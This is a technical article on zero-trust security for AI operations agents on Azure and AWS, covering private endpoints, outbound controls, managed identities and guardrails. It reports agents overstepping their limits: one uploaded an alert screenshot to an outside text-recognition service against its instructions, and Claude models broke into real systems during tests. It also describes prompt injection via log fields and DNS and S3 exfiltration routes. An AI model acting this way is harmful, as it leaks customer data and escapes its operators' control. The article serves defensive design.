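# Zero-trust architecture for AI-assisted DevOps: private networking, managed identities and agent guardrails

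## AI agents in operations, zero trust and the threats

DevOps is the practice of having one team both write software and keep it running, with automated pipelines that test and release each change. Keeping it running is called operations, and it involves watching logs and measurements, answering alarms, diagnosing failures, and changing servers, settings or deployment code to fix them. Companies now hand part of this work to operations agents, which are programs in which a language model reads operational data and calls tools to diagnose or change running systems. One example is Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells to customers of its Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, a common name for the engineering side of operations. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* says the product connects monitoring tools, incident platforms and source code repositories.

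An AI agent in operations needs wide access to be useful, and some of the text it reads comes from untrusted sources. Zero trust is a security design in which a system checks every request against identity, context and policy instead of trusting it because of where it comes from. For an operations agent, it usually has three layers. Private networking limits where the agent's traffic can go. Managed identities, which are software accounts whose credentials the cloud provider creates and renews, limit which resources the agent can access. Guardrails limit what it can do with that access.

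### From alert to repair

*Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent* (Samaddar, 2026) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of an outage staged on 4 February 2026. A script had switched off public network access to a database. At 07:59:35 an alarm fired because a web application was failing its health check, and the agent acknowledged it one second later. The agent read the application's configuration and two hours of request counts. It then searched the logs for calls to other services and found that all 80 calls to one database in the previous half hour had failed. The network looked healthy, since the database's name resolved to an address and its port answered, so the agent read the database server's settings and found public access disabled. The application could no longer reach the database because it had no private route to it. The agent completed its diagnosis by 08:10.

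The agent proposed three fixes. The quickest was to reopen public access and add a firewall rule admitting traffic from any Azure service. A stricter version admitted only the application's addresses. The slowest and safest was a private endpoint, a private address inside the customer's isolated network through which the application would reach the database. Samaddar approved the quickest fix at 08:16. The agent made the change within a minute, reran its log search, and by 08:20 found that all 65 calls had succeeded.

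Twenty minutes is fast and the diagnosis was right, but the repair is more troubling. A real company may have closed that database to the internet on purpose. Samaddar warns that the rule lets in any Azure service and recommends the other two repairs for production. The approval step worked as intended, but the chosen repair left the network boundary weaker than either alternative would have.

Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* divides the loop into seven stages: detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute and verify. During investigation, the agent tests possible causes against the evidence. In a worked example from Microsoft, the page that handles a company's orders starts returning errors. The agent first suspects a faulty release but rejects this because the last release went out three days ago and the errors began within the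 past half hour. It then suspects an overloaded database, and the measurements support this, with the database at 98 percent of its capacity and a single query taking 8.2 seconds. The agent traces the delay to a missing index on a table of 2.1 million rows.

Each stage needs its own access. In Azure, a role assignment gives an identity a set of permissions over certain resources. Resources belong to resource groups, which belong to a subscription, the unit Azure uses for billing. The roles below come from Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*.

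| Stage | What the agent does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Acknowledges the alarm, and later closes it | Monitoring Contributor, over the whole subscription |
| Investigate | Searches logs | Log Analytics Reader, over the resource group |
| Investigate | Reads measurements such as processor load | Monitoring Reader, over the resource group |
| Investigate | Reads the settings of servers and databases | Reader, over the resource group |
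| Explain and propose | Writes a diagnosis and a plan | Nothing further |
| Execute, after approval | Restarts a service or changes a setting | A contributor role for that type of resource, or an administrator's permissions for one operation |
| Verify | Repeats the log search | Log Analytics Reader, over the resource group |

The first row is easy to overlook. Microsoft offers two permission levels, Reader and Privileged, and recommends Reader for read-only diagnostics. But both levels include Monitoring Contributor, which lets the agent close alarms and change monitoring settings across the subscription. A misdirected Reader-level agent using only its own permissions could therefore silence an alarm about a server, though it could not restart the server.

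The agent's permissions also distinguish between commands that read and commands that write. According to Microsoft's *Diagnose with Azure observability in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent can run commands that show or list resources in any Azure service, but it needs approval for commands that update or scale them. In Samaddar's second test, which involved a virtual machine with an overloaded processor, the agent spent 32 of the repair's 39 minutes waiting for permission to run its first command, which only listed the busiest processes. Such delays give teams a reason to let the agent act without asking, and the product allows this. Microsoft writes that the agent "suggests—or executes" a remedy.

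### Zero trust

The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-207. Zero trust replaces the perimeter model, in which a company put a firewall between its own network and the internet, and anyone who logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of systems. This stopped working for two reasons. Staff began to work from home and on their own devices while companies moved data into cloud services, so no single boundary enclosed everything. Also, an attacker who got through the firewall met little resistance when moving to other systems. This is called lateral movement, and *Zero Trust Architecture* describes it as one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was already arguing against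 trust by network location in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for deciding accurately who can access what. Access is decided separately for each request and limited to the least privilege the request needs, and the designer assumes that an attacker is already on the network.

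Seven tenets follow from this. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts, so a request is not trusted just because it comes from the company's own network. Each grant of access covers one resource for one session, with only the permissions the task needs, and does not extend to other systems. The decision follows a policy based on the requester's identity, software and device, and may also depend on the time of day or unusual behaviour. The company monitors the security of its own machines and can refuse access to one with a known weakness. It checks identity and permission before it grants access, and keeps checking during the session. Finally, it collects what it can about its machines, traffic and access requests, and uses this to improve the policy. Rose and colleagues call the tenets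 an ideal and accept that an organisation may not fully achieve all of them.

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. For example, when an operations agent asks Azure to restart a service, it presents an access token, a short-lived signed statement of who is calling and for what. Azure decides by comparing the operation with the caller's role assignments, then enforces the decision by performing or refusing the restart.

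Where an enforcement point sits matters as much as how strict it is. Rose and colleagues compare enforcement to airport security, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the departure area then counts as trusted. Because a checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond where it stands, zero trust moves it as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the area behind it where trust goes unexamined.

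Rose and colleagues note that under zero trust, an attacker with a valid account can still do whatever that account is allowed to do. In their example, an intruder who has the credentials and computer of someone in human resources may well be able to open the employee database. Zero trust should still keep that intruder out of systems the employee had no right to use.

### What an agent adds

When an operations agent takes that employee's place, the attacker no longer has to steal anything. The attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they are processing. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a hijacked authorized agent. The agent passes authentication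 because its credentials are valid, and authorisation because its permissions cover the action. If it sends data out inside its requests to the language model, the data travels encrypted to an address that the firewall already allows. The paper is about supercomputing clusters, but this part of its argument does not depend on that setting.

In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker who could interact with a software agent might trick it into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They added that agents may face weaker authentication requirements than human administrators, such as a fixed key instead of multi-factor authentication.

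Longer chains of programs make this worse. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a client that logs in to an agent platform, which then calls a tool. The client's request depends on a tool with which the client has never established trust. In such deployments, the call to the tool does not identify the person who started the request, and the tool sometimes relies on a shared key with broad access.

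NIST has been examining how far existing identity practice applies to AI agents. It began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project would draw on the 2020 zero trust model, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In a follow-up post, NIST says many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's claim about old difficulties is fair for stolen keys and shared accounts, but it fits prompt injection less well, because the identity system works correctly and the harm happens anyway.

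An agent can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Patel (2026), in *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production*, compares agents to junior engineers who are quick and willing but have limited judgement and tend to make a problem go away without fully fixing it. In Samaddar's second test, the agent stopped the right two processes, but its written instructions let it stop any process of PowerShell, the Windows command language, that had used more than 60 seconds of processor time. Samaddar notes elsewhere in the same post that this figure counts all the processor time used since the process started. A harmless script that had been running for weeks could therefore exceed the limit.

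Patel would forbid agents to change identity roles at all. In Microsoft's training exercise, an agent repairs a failed product catalogue by giving the application a new identity and a role on its database, with a person approving each step. Under Patel's rule, the agent could describe this repair, but a person would have to make it. That limits how much agents can help with a kind of failure that Microsoft calls increasingly common.

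The company then has to enforce whichever rule it picks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a move from access control to action control, which enforces rules at the tool call, when the agent is about to act. A guardrail is any limit on what an agent may read, call or do. An enforced limit is a guardrail that ordinary software applies outside the agent's control, whatever the model decides, such as a firewall rule or a role assignment that doesn't include permission to delete. A model-judged limit depends on a model recognising a bad input or action. For example, Samaddar's instructions tell the agent never to stop a critical system process and to call a person instead, which leaves the model to judge whether a process is critical.

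Predictable rules can still check the wrong thing. In the processor test, a safety check refused the agent's command to delete a background job because delete operations are not allowed, although the command would have done very little harm. In the first test, the command that reopened the database deleted nothing, and it ran as soon as a person approved it.

Li and colleagues' tests of their system, AEGIS, support the same conclusion. AEGIS compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of permitted files, network addresses and tools. This comparison alone detected 75 percent of the attacks in their tests, and adding a list of known attack patterns raised the figure to 100 percent. They built the attacks themselves, in four types, so the 100 percent figure is weak evidence that AEGIS would detect a new type. The 75 percent figure is more instructive because it illustrates a limit of the profile,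 which can only catch attacks that depart from permitted behaviour.

### An online shop and seven threats

A fictional online shop that runs on Azure serves as an example. Customers browse a catalogue and place orders through a web application. An order database behind a private endpoint stores their names, addresses and purchases. The shop keeps separate resources for staging, where engineers test changes, and for production, which serves customers.

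The shop's operations agent reads logs and measurements, has access to the code repository, and can restart services. It has little reason to read the orders, because it could find a fault like the missing index from the database's load, query timings and query plan. Several engineers send it requests in a chat window, and some of them have fewer permissions than the agent does.

Seven threats face this shop:

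1. An outsider reaches a service over the internet. Somebody with no account finds that the order database or a staging server answers at a public address, and starts looking for a way in.
2. An attacker steals a credential. With a password, key or access token that belongs to the agent or an engineer, the attacker can make requests that look legitimate.
3. Data that the agent reads contains malicious instructions. A customer types commands into the delivery-note field, the application copies the note into a log, and the agent reads the log while investigating an error.
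4. The agent makes a mistake of its own. It misreads the evidence and restarts a healthy service, or it runs in production a command that belonged in staging.
5. A colleague borrows the agent's authority. An engineer with no right to change production asks the agent to do it, which makes the agent a confused deputy, a program with more authority than its caller; Microsoft's roles meet this case by holding the agent to a draft plan until an administrator approves.
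6. An attacker compromises a package or a tool server. The harmful code arrives in a software library that the shop installs, or in an MCP server, a program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol.
7. The agent provider's platform has a fault. A flaw on Microsoft's side could expose the shop's data or stop the agent working even if the shop had configured everything correctly, and Rose and colleagues warn that a customer may be unable to leave a troubled provider without extreme cost.

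## Private endpoints and control of outbound traffic

The shop in the example keeps its order database behind a private endpoint, which blocks access from the public internet. The endpoint does not limit where the shop's operations agent can send the data it reads, so the shop also needs to restrict the agent's outbound traffic. Both controls are called private networking, which makes it easy to set up one and assume the other is in place.

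### How a private endpoint works

By default, an Azure database has a public address. Programs find it by looking up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. Anyone on the internet can do the same lookup and try to connect. The database's firewall may reject the attempt, but only after the attempt has reached it.

A private endpoint gives the database a second address inside the customer's isolated network, which Azure calls a virtual network. Microsoft describes the endpoint as a network interface that keeps the same private address for as long as it exists. AWS PrivateLink and Google Cloud's Private Service Connect do the same job.

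When the shop's web application saves an order, the connection takes these steps:

1. The application looks up the database's usual name. The name stays the same, so nobody has to rewrite the application.
2. Azure's public DNS holds an alias for that name. The alias redirects the lookup to a second name, which contains the word "privatelink".
3. The shop has linked a private DNS zone to its virtual network. A private zone is a set of name records that only linked networks can use. This one has a record for the second name, and the lookup returns a private address such as 10.1.2.5.
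4. The application connects to that address without leaving its own network, and the endpoint forwards the traffic to the database over Microsoft's backbone network.
5. The database checks the application's credentials as it would on any other connection.

An administrator then has to switch off public access, because adding a private endpoint does not necessarily close the public route and can leave the database reachable from the internet. In Samaddar's staged outage, public access was off but there was no private endpoint to replace it.

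Only the client's side can start connections through the endpoint, so the database cannot use it to open a connection into the shop's network. If someone without rights over the database requests an endpoint to it, the connection stays pending until the database's owner approves it.

Each endpoint also connects to one specific resource. Microsoft's *What is Azure Private Link?* presents this as protection against data leakage, since a program cannot use the endpoint to reach any other customer's database. The protection covers only traffic through the endpoint, so the program can still send data to another database over the internet unless something blocks its public traffic.

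### When private names fail

The private zone in step 3 can break systems that nobody meant to change. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in January 2026. In their scenario, a virtual machine in one network reads files from a storage account at its public address. Someone then creates a private endpoint for that account in a second network and links the private zone for storage to the first network as well. Azure now sends the machine's lookup to the private zone, which has no record for the account. The lookup fails, so the machine can't reach its files, although the account's public address still works.

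Unit 42 found that over 5 percent of Azure storage accounts have a configuration that exposes them to this kind of outage. An administrator or a security vendor could cause one by accident, and an attacker with access to the environment could cause one on purpose.

Creating a private endpoint was the safest of the three repairs in Samaddar's test, but an operations agent that makes a repair like that can cut off a different application in a network it never examined. Before approving the repair, an engineer would want to know which networks use the private DNS zone and what else those networks connect to.

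Microsoft's *Fallback to internet for Azure Private DNS zones* describes a partial remedy, a setting that makes Azure retry failed private lookups in public DNS. The machine in Unit 42's example would be able to reach its files again, but over the public address instead of the private route. A resource that refuses public connections would stay unreachable. The alternative is to add the missing record by hand, which Unit 42 considers less suitable for large production environments because of the extra work.

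The agent's own connections also depend on these zones. According to Microsoft's *Configure Network Controls*, connecting the agent to a virtual network turns on private name resolution automatically, but the customer still has to link the right zones. If those zones aren't linked, the agent may fail to connect or fall back to public endpoints. A fallback is more likely than a failed connection to go unnoticed, because the agent's queries keep working.

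### Traffic in and traffic out

Outbound traffic consists of the connections that the agent opens to other systems. If the agent finds a customer's address in a log while investigating a failed order, the database's private endpoint does not stop the agent from sending that address to an outside website. Strict limits on the agent's outbound traffic also do not protect a staging server that can be reached at a public address.

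Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* gives two reasons to control outbound traffic. An agent with sensitive data and unrestricted internet access can leak that data, and it may also fetch a web page containing a prompt injection. Blocking the page prevents the second problem, but it would not stop the agent from reading a malicious command that a customer typed into the shop's delivery-note field, because the agent reads that text from the shop's own logs.

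Management commands, such as restarting a server, scaling a service or changing a setting, go through Azure Resource Manager. Microsoft's *Azure Observability in VNET Environments* describes this as a public service that any authenticated client can reach, no matter how isolated the resource is. Someone who steals the agent's access token could therefore restart a server inside a private network from anywhere on the internet, if the agent's role assignments permit it.

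The private boundary is a setting that a management command can change. In Samaddar's test, the agent used such a command to reopen the database, and isolating the database's network would not have stopped the command. The agent's permissions and the approval step limited its use of such commands.

### Azure SRE Agent's network modes

Azure SRE Agent runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, outside the customer's virtual network. Before Microsoft added network integration, the agent therefore could not reach resources that accept only private connections. It could not search logs available only through a private endpoint, query a private PostgreSQL database, or fetch secrets from a vault behind a firewall.

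As a workaround for logs, Microsoft suggested placing a small program, called an Azure Function, inside the customer's network. The agent called the function, which searched the private logs through their private endpoint and returned the results. However, the function had to accept calls from outside the network, which opened a new route to logs the customer had taken off the internet. Microsoft's sample included an authentication setup for the function, and the privacy of the logs then depended on it.

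The newer approach sends the agent's own traffic into the customer's network. Microsoft's *Network Controls*, in its October 2026 version, describes three modes:

- **Unrestricted** is the default. The agent can reach any address on the internet. Microsoft recommends this mode for development and testing without sensitive data.
- **Limited** blocks every destination except those on a list, which can include wildcard patterns. The traffic does not pass through the customer's network.
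- **Azure VNet** sends much of the agent's outbound traffic through a subnet, a section of the customer's virtual network reserved for the agent. The customer's firewall rules, DNS settings and network logs apply to that traffic. The agent can also reach private endpoints and, over a VPN or a dedicated line, machines on the company's own premises.

Even in Azure VNet mode, a good deal of traffic takes other paths:

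| Traffic | Path in Azure VNet mode | Customer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, databases, key vaults and clusters in Azure | Customer's network | On this path by default |
| Systems on the company's premises | Customer's network | Works if the network's routes allow it |
| Orchestration, model endpoints and the agent's telemetry | Microsoft's managed network | None |
| Connectors | Public internet | None |
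| Package registries, code repositories and remote MCP servers | Microsoft's managed network with a switch on, otherwise the customer's network | A switch for each registry and code host, and one for all remote MCP servers |
| Additional hosts | Microsoft's managed network | A list that the customer writes |
| Private connections into the agent | Not supported | None |

The row for orchestration and model endpoints matters most for confidentiality. A language model must receive a log line to interpret it, so whatever the agent reads from the customer's systems can leave on this path. The customer's firewall cannot inspect or block this traffic. A company that chooses Azure VNet mode is still trusting Microsoft with the contents of its logs, and the mode does not protect against the seventh threat, a fault in the provider's own platform.

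Connectors link the agent to other services over the public internet, and no setting can move this traffic into the customer's network. The table lists connectors separately from remote MCP servers, but Microsoft elsewhere uses the term "MCP connectors" for links to monitoring products such as Datadog and Splunk. A team that relies on one of these links should check its firewall logs to see which path the traffic takes.

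The last row concerns the engineers who use the agent. They cannot reach it through their own private endpoint, and Microsoft's *Network Requirements* lists public domains for the agent's portal, API and chat. These entry points therefore stay on the internet in every mode, and the login protects them.

#### The bypass switches

The switches exist because a basic firewall filters by numeric address, which is difficult for some useful services. GitHub, for example, uses a large set of addresses that changes often. Azure maintains address lists, called service tags, for its own services but not for GitHub, so customers have to keep their own list. If that list goes out of date, the firewall blocks the agent. A more capable firewall can filter by hostname, and Microsoft calls the switches a transitional aid for companies that do not have one yet.

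Each switch lets a category of traffic bypass the customer's firewall. The shop could leave most of them off. It could install the agent's software packages in advance, which Microsoft supports for Python packages and .NET command-line tools, and add a hostname rule for its code repository to its own firewall.

Only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can change the switches. A company can also disable them for everyone with Azure Policy, which enforces rules on Azure settings. This is safer because an administrator under pressure during an outage has a good reason to turn a switch on and may forget to turn it off.

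#### What changed in the documentation

Microsoft previously claimed that network integration covered more traffic. In early June 2026, it told customers that "every outbound call" went through their virtual network with this integration, and it called the strictest mode "Full VNet", although the same page listed connectors as an exception further down. By late June, Microsoft had renamed the mode and added a table of platform and connector exceptions, but kept the sentence about every outbound call. In the October version, Microsoft omits that sentence and says that platform traffic never enters the customer's network.

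The late June table already contradicted the sentence above it, so the wording was probably wrong from the start and the routing may never have changed. The wording still matters because a security team that relied on it may have told auditors that the firewall log recorded everything the agent sent, when model requests and connector traffic were never in that log.

The October page also corrects a practical detail. Earlier instructions accepted a subnet of 16 addresses, and Azure now rejects anything smaller than 32.

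According to the June documentation, the agent could run commands on a private Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs applications in containers, only under its own identity. A team that wanted on-behalf-of access, in which the agent acts with a particular person's permissions, had to leave the cluster's management address open to the public. Microsoft's October list of limitations omits this conflict between network and identity controls, so Microsoft may have resolved it.

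#### Audit and blocked calls

The Network audit view lists the agent's allowed and denied outbound requests, with the host, method, path and decision for each. Administrators can use it to find out why the agent could not reach something. But Microsoft warns that the view covers only the agent's own outbound policy decisions and leaves out some connector, platform, firewall, DNS and proxy events. A lack of suspicious entries is therefore weak evidence that no data left. An investigator would also need the firewall and DNS logs, and whatever records Microsoft provides for connectors and the platform.

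When the network blocks a call, the agent reports the failure and continues with the sources it can still reach. That is sensible during an outage, but the agent can then give a confident diagnosis based on partial evidence. If the agent in the shop could not reach the database's measurements, it might settle on its first suspicion, a faulty release. Whoever approves the repair should read the list of failed connections before the diagnosis.

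### The text-recognition incident

In its account of the agent's first year in production, Microsoft describes a test that gave the company its own reason to take outbound traffic seriously. An alert contained a screenshot, but the agent had no tool for reading images. It searched for another way, found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the text that came back.

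Nobody had attacked the agent, and each step was a reasonable way to finish the task. The image was only test data, but with a real alert, the agent could have sent a customer's information to an unknown company, which might have kept a copy in its logs. The network allowed the transfer even though the agent's instructions prohibited it.

At the time, code written by the model ran on the same machine as the software that supervised the agent, with that machine's network access. Microsoft moved the code into a separate small virtual machine and applied a default-deny rule to its outbound traffic, which blocks every destination that isn't expressly permitted. The rule sits outside the virtual machine, where the model's code cannot change it. If the agent tries to upload a screenshot to a destination that isn't permitted, the network blocks the request.

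Here an enforced limit replaced an instruction, and it works even for destinations that nobody thought of when writing the prompt.

Microsoft's account is hard to reconcile with its product settings, though. It describes default-deny as part of the rebuilt agent, but the October documentation and Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* both give Unrestricted as the default mode for customers. The *Frequently Asked Questions* also says the agent works fully without a virtual network. A customer who wants protection against a similar upload should choose one of the other two modes and test it, because the default appears to permit such an upload.

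### Leaks through name lookups

Blocking connections does not necessarily block DNS. When a program looks up a name, its request passes between name servers until it reaches one responsible for that name. Whoever runs that server can see the name, which can contain data, so an attacker may receive information from a machine that cannot open an ordinary connection to the outside.

Researchers found this weakness in AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that runs code for AI agents. AWS had advertised its sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". On 1 September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust reported that code in this mode could still look up outside domain names. BeyondTrust (2026) later showed that an attacker could use these lookups to control the sandbox and copy files out of it. Unit 42 found the same weakness independently and reported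 it in November 2025.

AWS took more than seven months to close the leak. It released a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the leak on 15 April. AWS explained that customers wanted to use Amazon S3, the company's file storage service, from inside the sandbox, which needed name lookups to reach it.

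The sandbox's role allowed it to read the files in BeyondTrust's demonstration, so narrower permissions would have reduced the loss. But according to Unit 42, customers who trust a sandbox often give it powerful roles that they would never give a tool with open internet access. A flaw in the network layer then does more damage, because the customer relied on network isolation and granted broader permissions.

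AWS recommended its private network mode to customers who needed complete isolation. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested that advice on 26 April 2026 by running the same script in each mode:

| Mode | Outside connections | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Open | Answered |
| Sandbox, after AWS's changes | Only to Amazon S3 | Refused |
| Private network with no internet route | Blocked | Answered |
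| The same private network with a DNS firewall | Blocked | Refused |

The third row is surprising because the lookups worked even though Gebala's private network had no route to the internet and connections to outside addresses timed out. They worked because AWS provides each private network with a DNS server that queries outside servers on its behalf. Gebala then added a DNS firewall, which restricts the names a network may look up, and allowed only Amazon's own names. Outside lookups stopped, and the agent's AWS services kept working.

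Gebala tested one account in one region and did not send any data out through the lookups. The test therefore shows only that the path was open, while BeyondTrust's demonstration in sandbox mode shows what an attacker can do with such a path. Unit 42 also reports that AWS recommends a DNS firewall for this purpose. A customer that followed the advice to move to a private network but did not add the firewall would have left open the leak it was trying to avoid. At the time of Gebala's test, it would even have been more exposed to that leak than in the sandbox.

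In Azure VNet mode, the customer's own DNS settings apply to traffic that goes through its network. The customer can use them to restrict which names the agent may look up, and its DNS logs are a better place than the Network audit view to search for suspicious lookups.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

After AWS closed the lookup leak, the sandbox could still reach Amazon S3 by design. S3 stores the files of many unrelated customers in separate containers called buckets. *Global S3*, by the security company Sonrai Security, found that code in the sandbox could read from and write to other organisations' buckets. An attacker could therefore use their own bucket to send commands to the sandbox and receive data from it.

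Gebala had raised a similar possibility and proposed narrowing the sandbox's role as the defence. Sonrai Security's test shows that this would not be enough, because the sandbox could use some outside buckets with no role of its own. The company recommends private network mode, with a policy on the S3 connection that lists the permitted buckets. It does not call the behaviour a vulnerability, because AWS intended the sandbox to reach S3 and cannot know which buckets each customer needs.

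AWS's *Resource management* now describes the sandbox more carefully, as having "limited external network access". AWS's automated compliance check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* fails a code interpreter in public or sandbox mode and accepts only a private network.

An Azure private endpoint avoids part of this problem because it connects to a single storage account. If the shop gives its agent a private endpoint to its own account and blocks the public route to Azure storage, the agent cannot upload files to an attacker's Azure storage account. A firewall rule that permits all Azure storage names is tempting because it is quick to write, but it would undo this protection.

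Outbound traffic to code hosts is harder to control. The shop's agent needs GitHub to read deployment code and propose changes, but an attacker can also open a GitHub account and could use a malicious instruction to make the agent put customer data in the attacker's repository. A rule that permits GitHub by hostname permits both the shop's repository and the attacker's. To distinguish them, the firewall has to read the repository name in the request, which encryption hides unless the company decrypts and inspects the traffic. Limited mode has the same weakness, since Microsoft describes it as host-level control.

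Microsoft accepts that lists of permitted destinations are insufficient, because the places where a thief would send a stolen credential are often places the agent has to reach. Its solution is a credential broker, which supplies a credential only for the repository and operation that a request needs.

The list of permitted destinations still has to be short. A list that includes GitHub would have stopped the screenshot from reaching the text-recognition service, and it would stop any attacker whose instructions point to an ordinary website. But an attacker who knows which services the company uses can get past the list by pointing to one of those instead.

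### Testing the isolation

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) shows the danger of untested isolation. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises on machines that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and concluded that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

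Microsoft's setup guide for Azure VNet mode ends with a test in which the administrator asks the agent to query a resource behind a private endpoint. A successful answer confirms that the private route works, but it doesn't show whether other routes are blocked.

The shop would also need to test that its controls block forbidden traffic. From the environment where the agent's commands run, an engineer could try to open an unlisted website, look up an outside domain name and upload a harmless file to a storage account the shop does not own. All three attempts should fail. If the shop permits GitHub, the engineer should also try to push a file to an unrelated test repository, and should expect a filter that checks only hostnames to allow the push. The tests are worth repeating whenever somebody changes a firewall rule, adds a connector or turns on a bypass switch.

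## Managed identities and acting for other people

Network rules cannot stop a management command that reaches Azure's public endpoint with a valid access token, so any limits on the command must come from the identity behind the token. The shop's operations agent has its own managed identity, and an administrator can also lend it permissions for a particular job. Either way, the identity Azure checks may have far more authority than the person who made the request.

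### One request from start to finish

Microsoft creates a managed identity for every Azure SRE Agent. Suppose the shop's agent has to restart the web application and has permission to do so. The request takes these steps:

1. The agent's software asks a local service for a token. Only programs on the same machine can reach this service. The request contains no password, but it names the system that the agent wants to call, which here is Azure Resource Manager.
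2. The local service contacts Microsoft Entra ID, the identity provider for Azure, and authenticates with a credential that Azure stores and renews.
3. Entra ID creates a token and signs it. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, which Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, describe as a set of claims that an issuer can sign or encrypt. The claims include the agent's identity, its tenant, an audience and an expiry time. A tenant is one organisation's own directory of accounts, and the audience is the system meant to accept the token.
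4. The agent sends the restart command to Azure Resource Manager with the token attached.
5. Azure Resource Manager checks the token, looks up the agent's role assignments, and performs or refuses the restart.

The final step combines five checks, and each one prevents a different kind of misuse:

| Check | What it establishes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Entra ID issued the token | Anyone could write their own token |
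| Expiry | The token is still current | A stolen token would work forever |
| Audience | The token is meant for this system | Someone could reuse a token issued for another system |
| Tenant | The caller belongs to an organisation with access here | An outsider could get in with an account from their own company |
| Role assignment | The caller may do this to this resource | Any account in the company could restart anything |

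Access tokens commonly last about an hour, but Azure can cache a managed identity's token for around 24 hours, so a company planning for token theft should not rely on the shorter figure. Removing the agent's role is faster than waiting for the token to expire. It usually affects existing tokens within minutes because Azure looks up role assignments when a request arrives.

### Fewer stored passwords, but live tokens

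With a managed identity, a team doesn't have to create, store or replace a password for its agent. Many teams still manage such credentials themselves. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo write that long-lived API keys are often the fastest way to get an agent prototype working. An API key is a fixed string that a service accepts from whoever sends it. They add that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

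Stored secrets also make it harder to recover from an attack. *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers used a flaw in Azure API Management, a gateway for companies' software interfaces, to target secrets at firms including Equinor and Skagerak Energi. *Microsoft remediates Azure flaw following attacks against Norwegian energy giants* (Jones, 2026) explains that Microsoft closed the flaw but still advised customers to replace their credentials. The fix does not invalidate a copied password, so somebody has to find every system that uses the password and change it there. A managed identity avoids that work for the agent's own login, but the agent may still need keys for services outside Azure.

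An attacker can still steal a live token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. One defence is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. The client signs each request with that key, so an attacker who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST recommends this kind of protection for both people and software.

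*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is draft advice for US agencies and cloud providers. NIST (2026) released the final version in September. It covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

An attacker may not need to steal a token, because the local token service gives tokens to programs on the agent's machine without requiring a password. If the shop's agent installs and runs a harmful package on that machine, the package can request a token the same way the agent does. Azure would accept the request as a valid one from the agent's identity. A credential broker reduces this risk by keeping tokens out of the sandbox.

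The whole arrangement also depends on Entra ID. In August 2026, Microsoft fixed an Entra ID flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0, which attackers had already exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026). Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything. They could have done little anyway, because every check in the table relies on information that Entra ID has signed.

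### Identities outside Azure

Suppose the shop keeps copies of its logs in AWS. The agent can reach them through federation, in which one provider accepts identities issued by another. This avoids the problem of stored secrets, because the agent doesn't need to keep an AWS key. An AWS administrator registers the shop's Entra tenant as a trusted issuer and specifies which identity may use which AWS role. The agent then exchanges an Entra token for temporary AWS credentials. Google Cloud has a similar arrangement.

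The rule on the AWS side should name the agent's identity. If it accepts any token from the shop's tenant, every program with an account there can use the same role.

A company that runs its own agents on several platforms can also use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving programs cryptographic identities. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, examines the program requesting an identity, for example by checking which container image it came from. If the program matches a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived signed document that other systems can verify. NIST lists SPIFFE and SPIRE among the standards it may use for agents.

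### Choosing the agent's permissions

A role assignment can cover one resource, a resource group or a whole subscription, and the role applies to everything inside that scope. A Reader role lets the agent view resources and their settings, while a Contributor role lets it change them.

The shop has one resource group for staging and another for production. A cautious setup would give the agent the Reader role on both and a contributor role for the web application in staging only. If the agent ran a staging command in production by mistake, Azure would refuse it. The agent would need a separate, narrow role to restart production services, or an administrator's permission each time.

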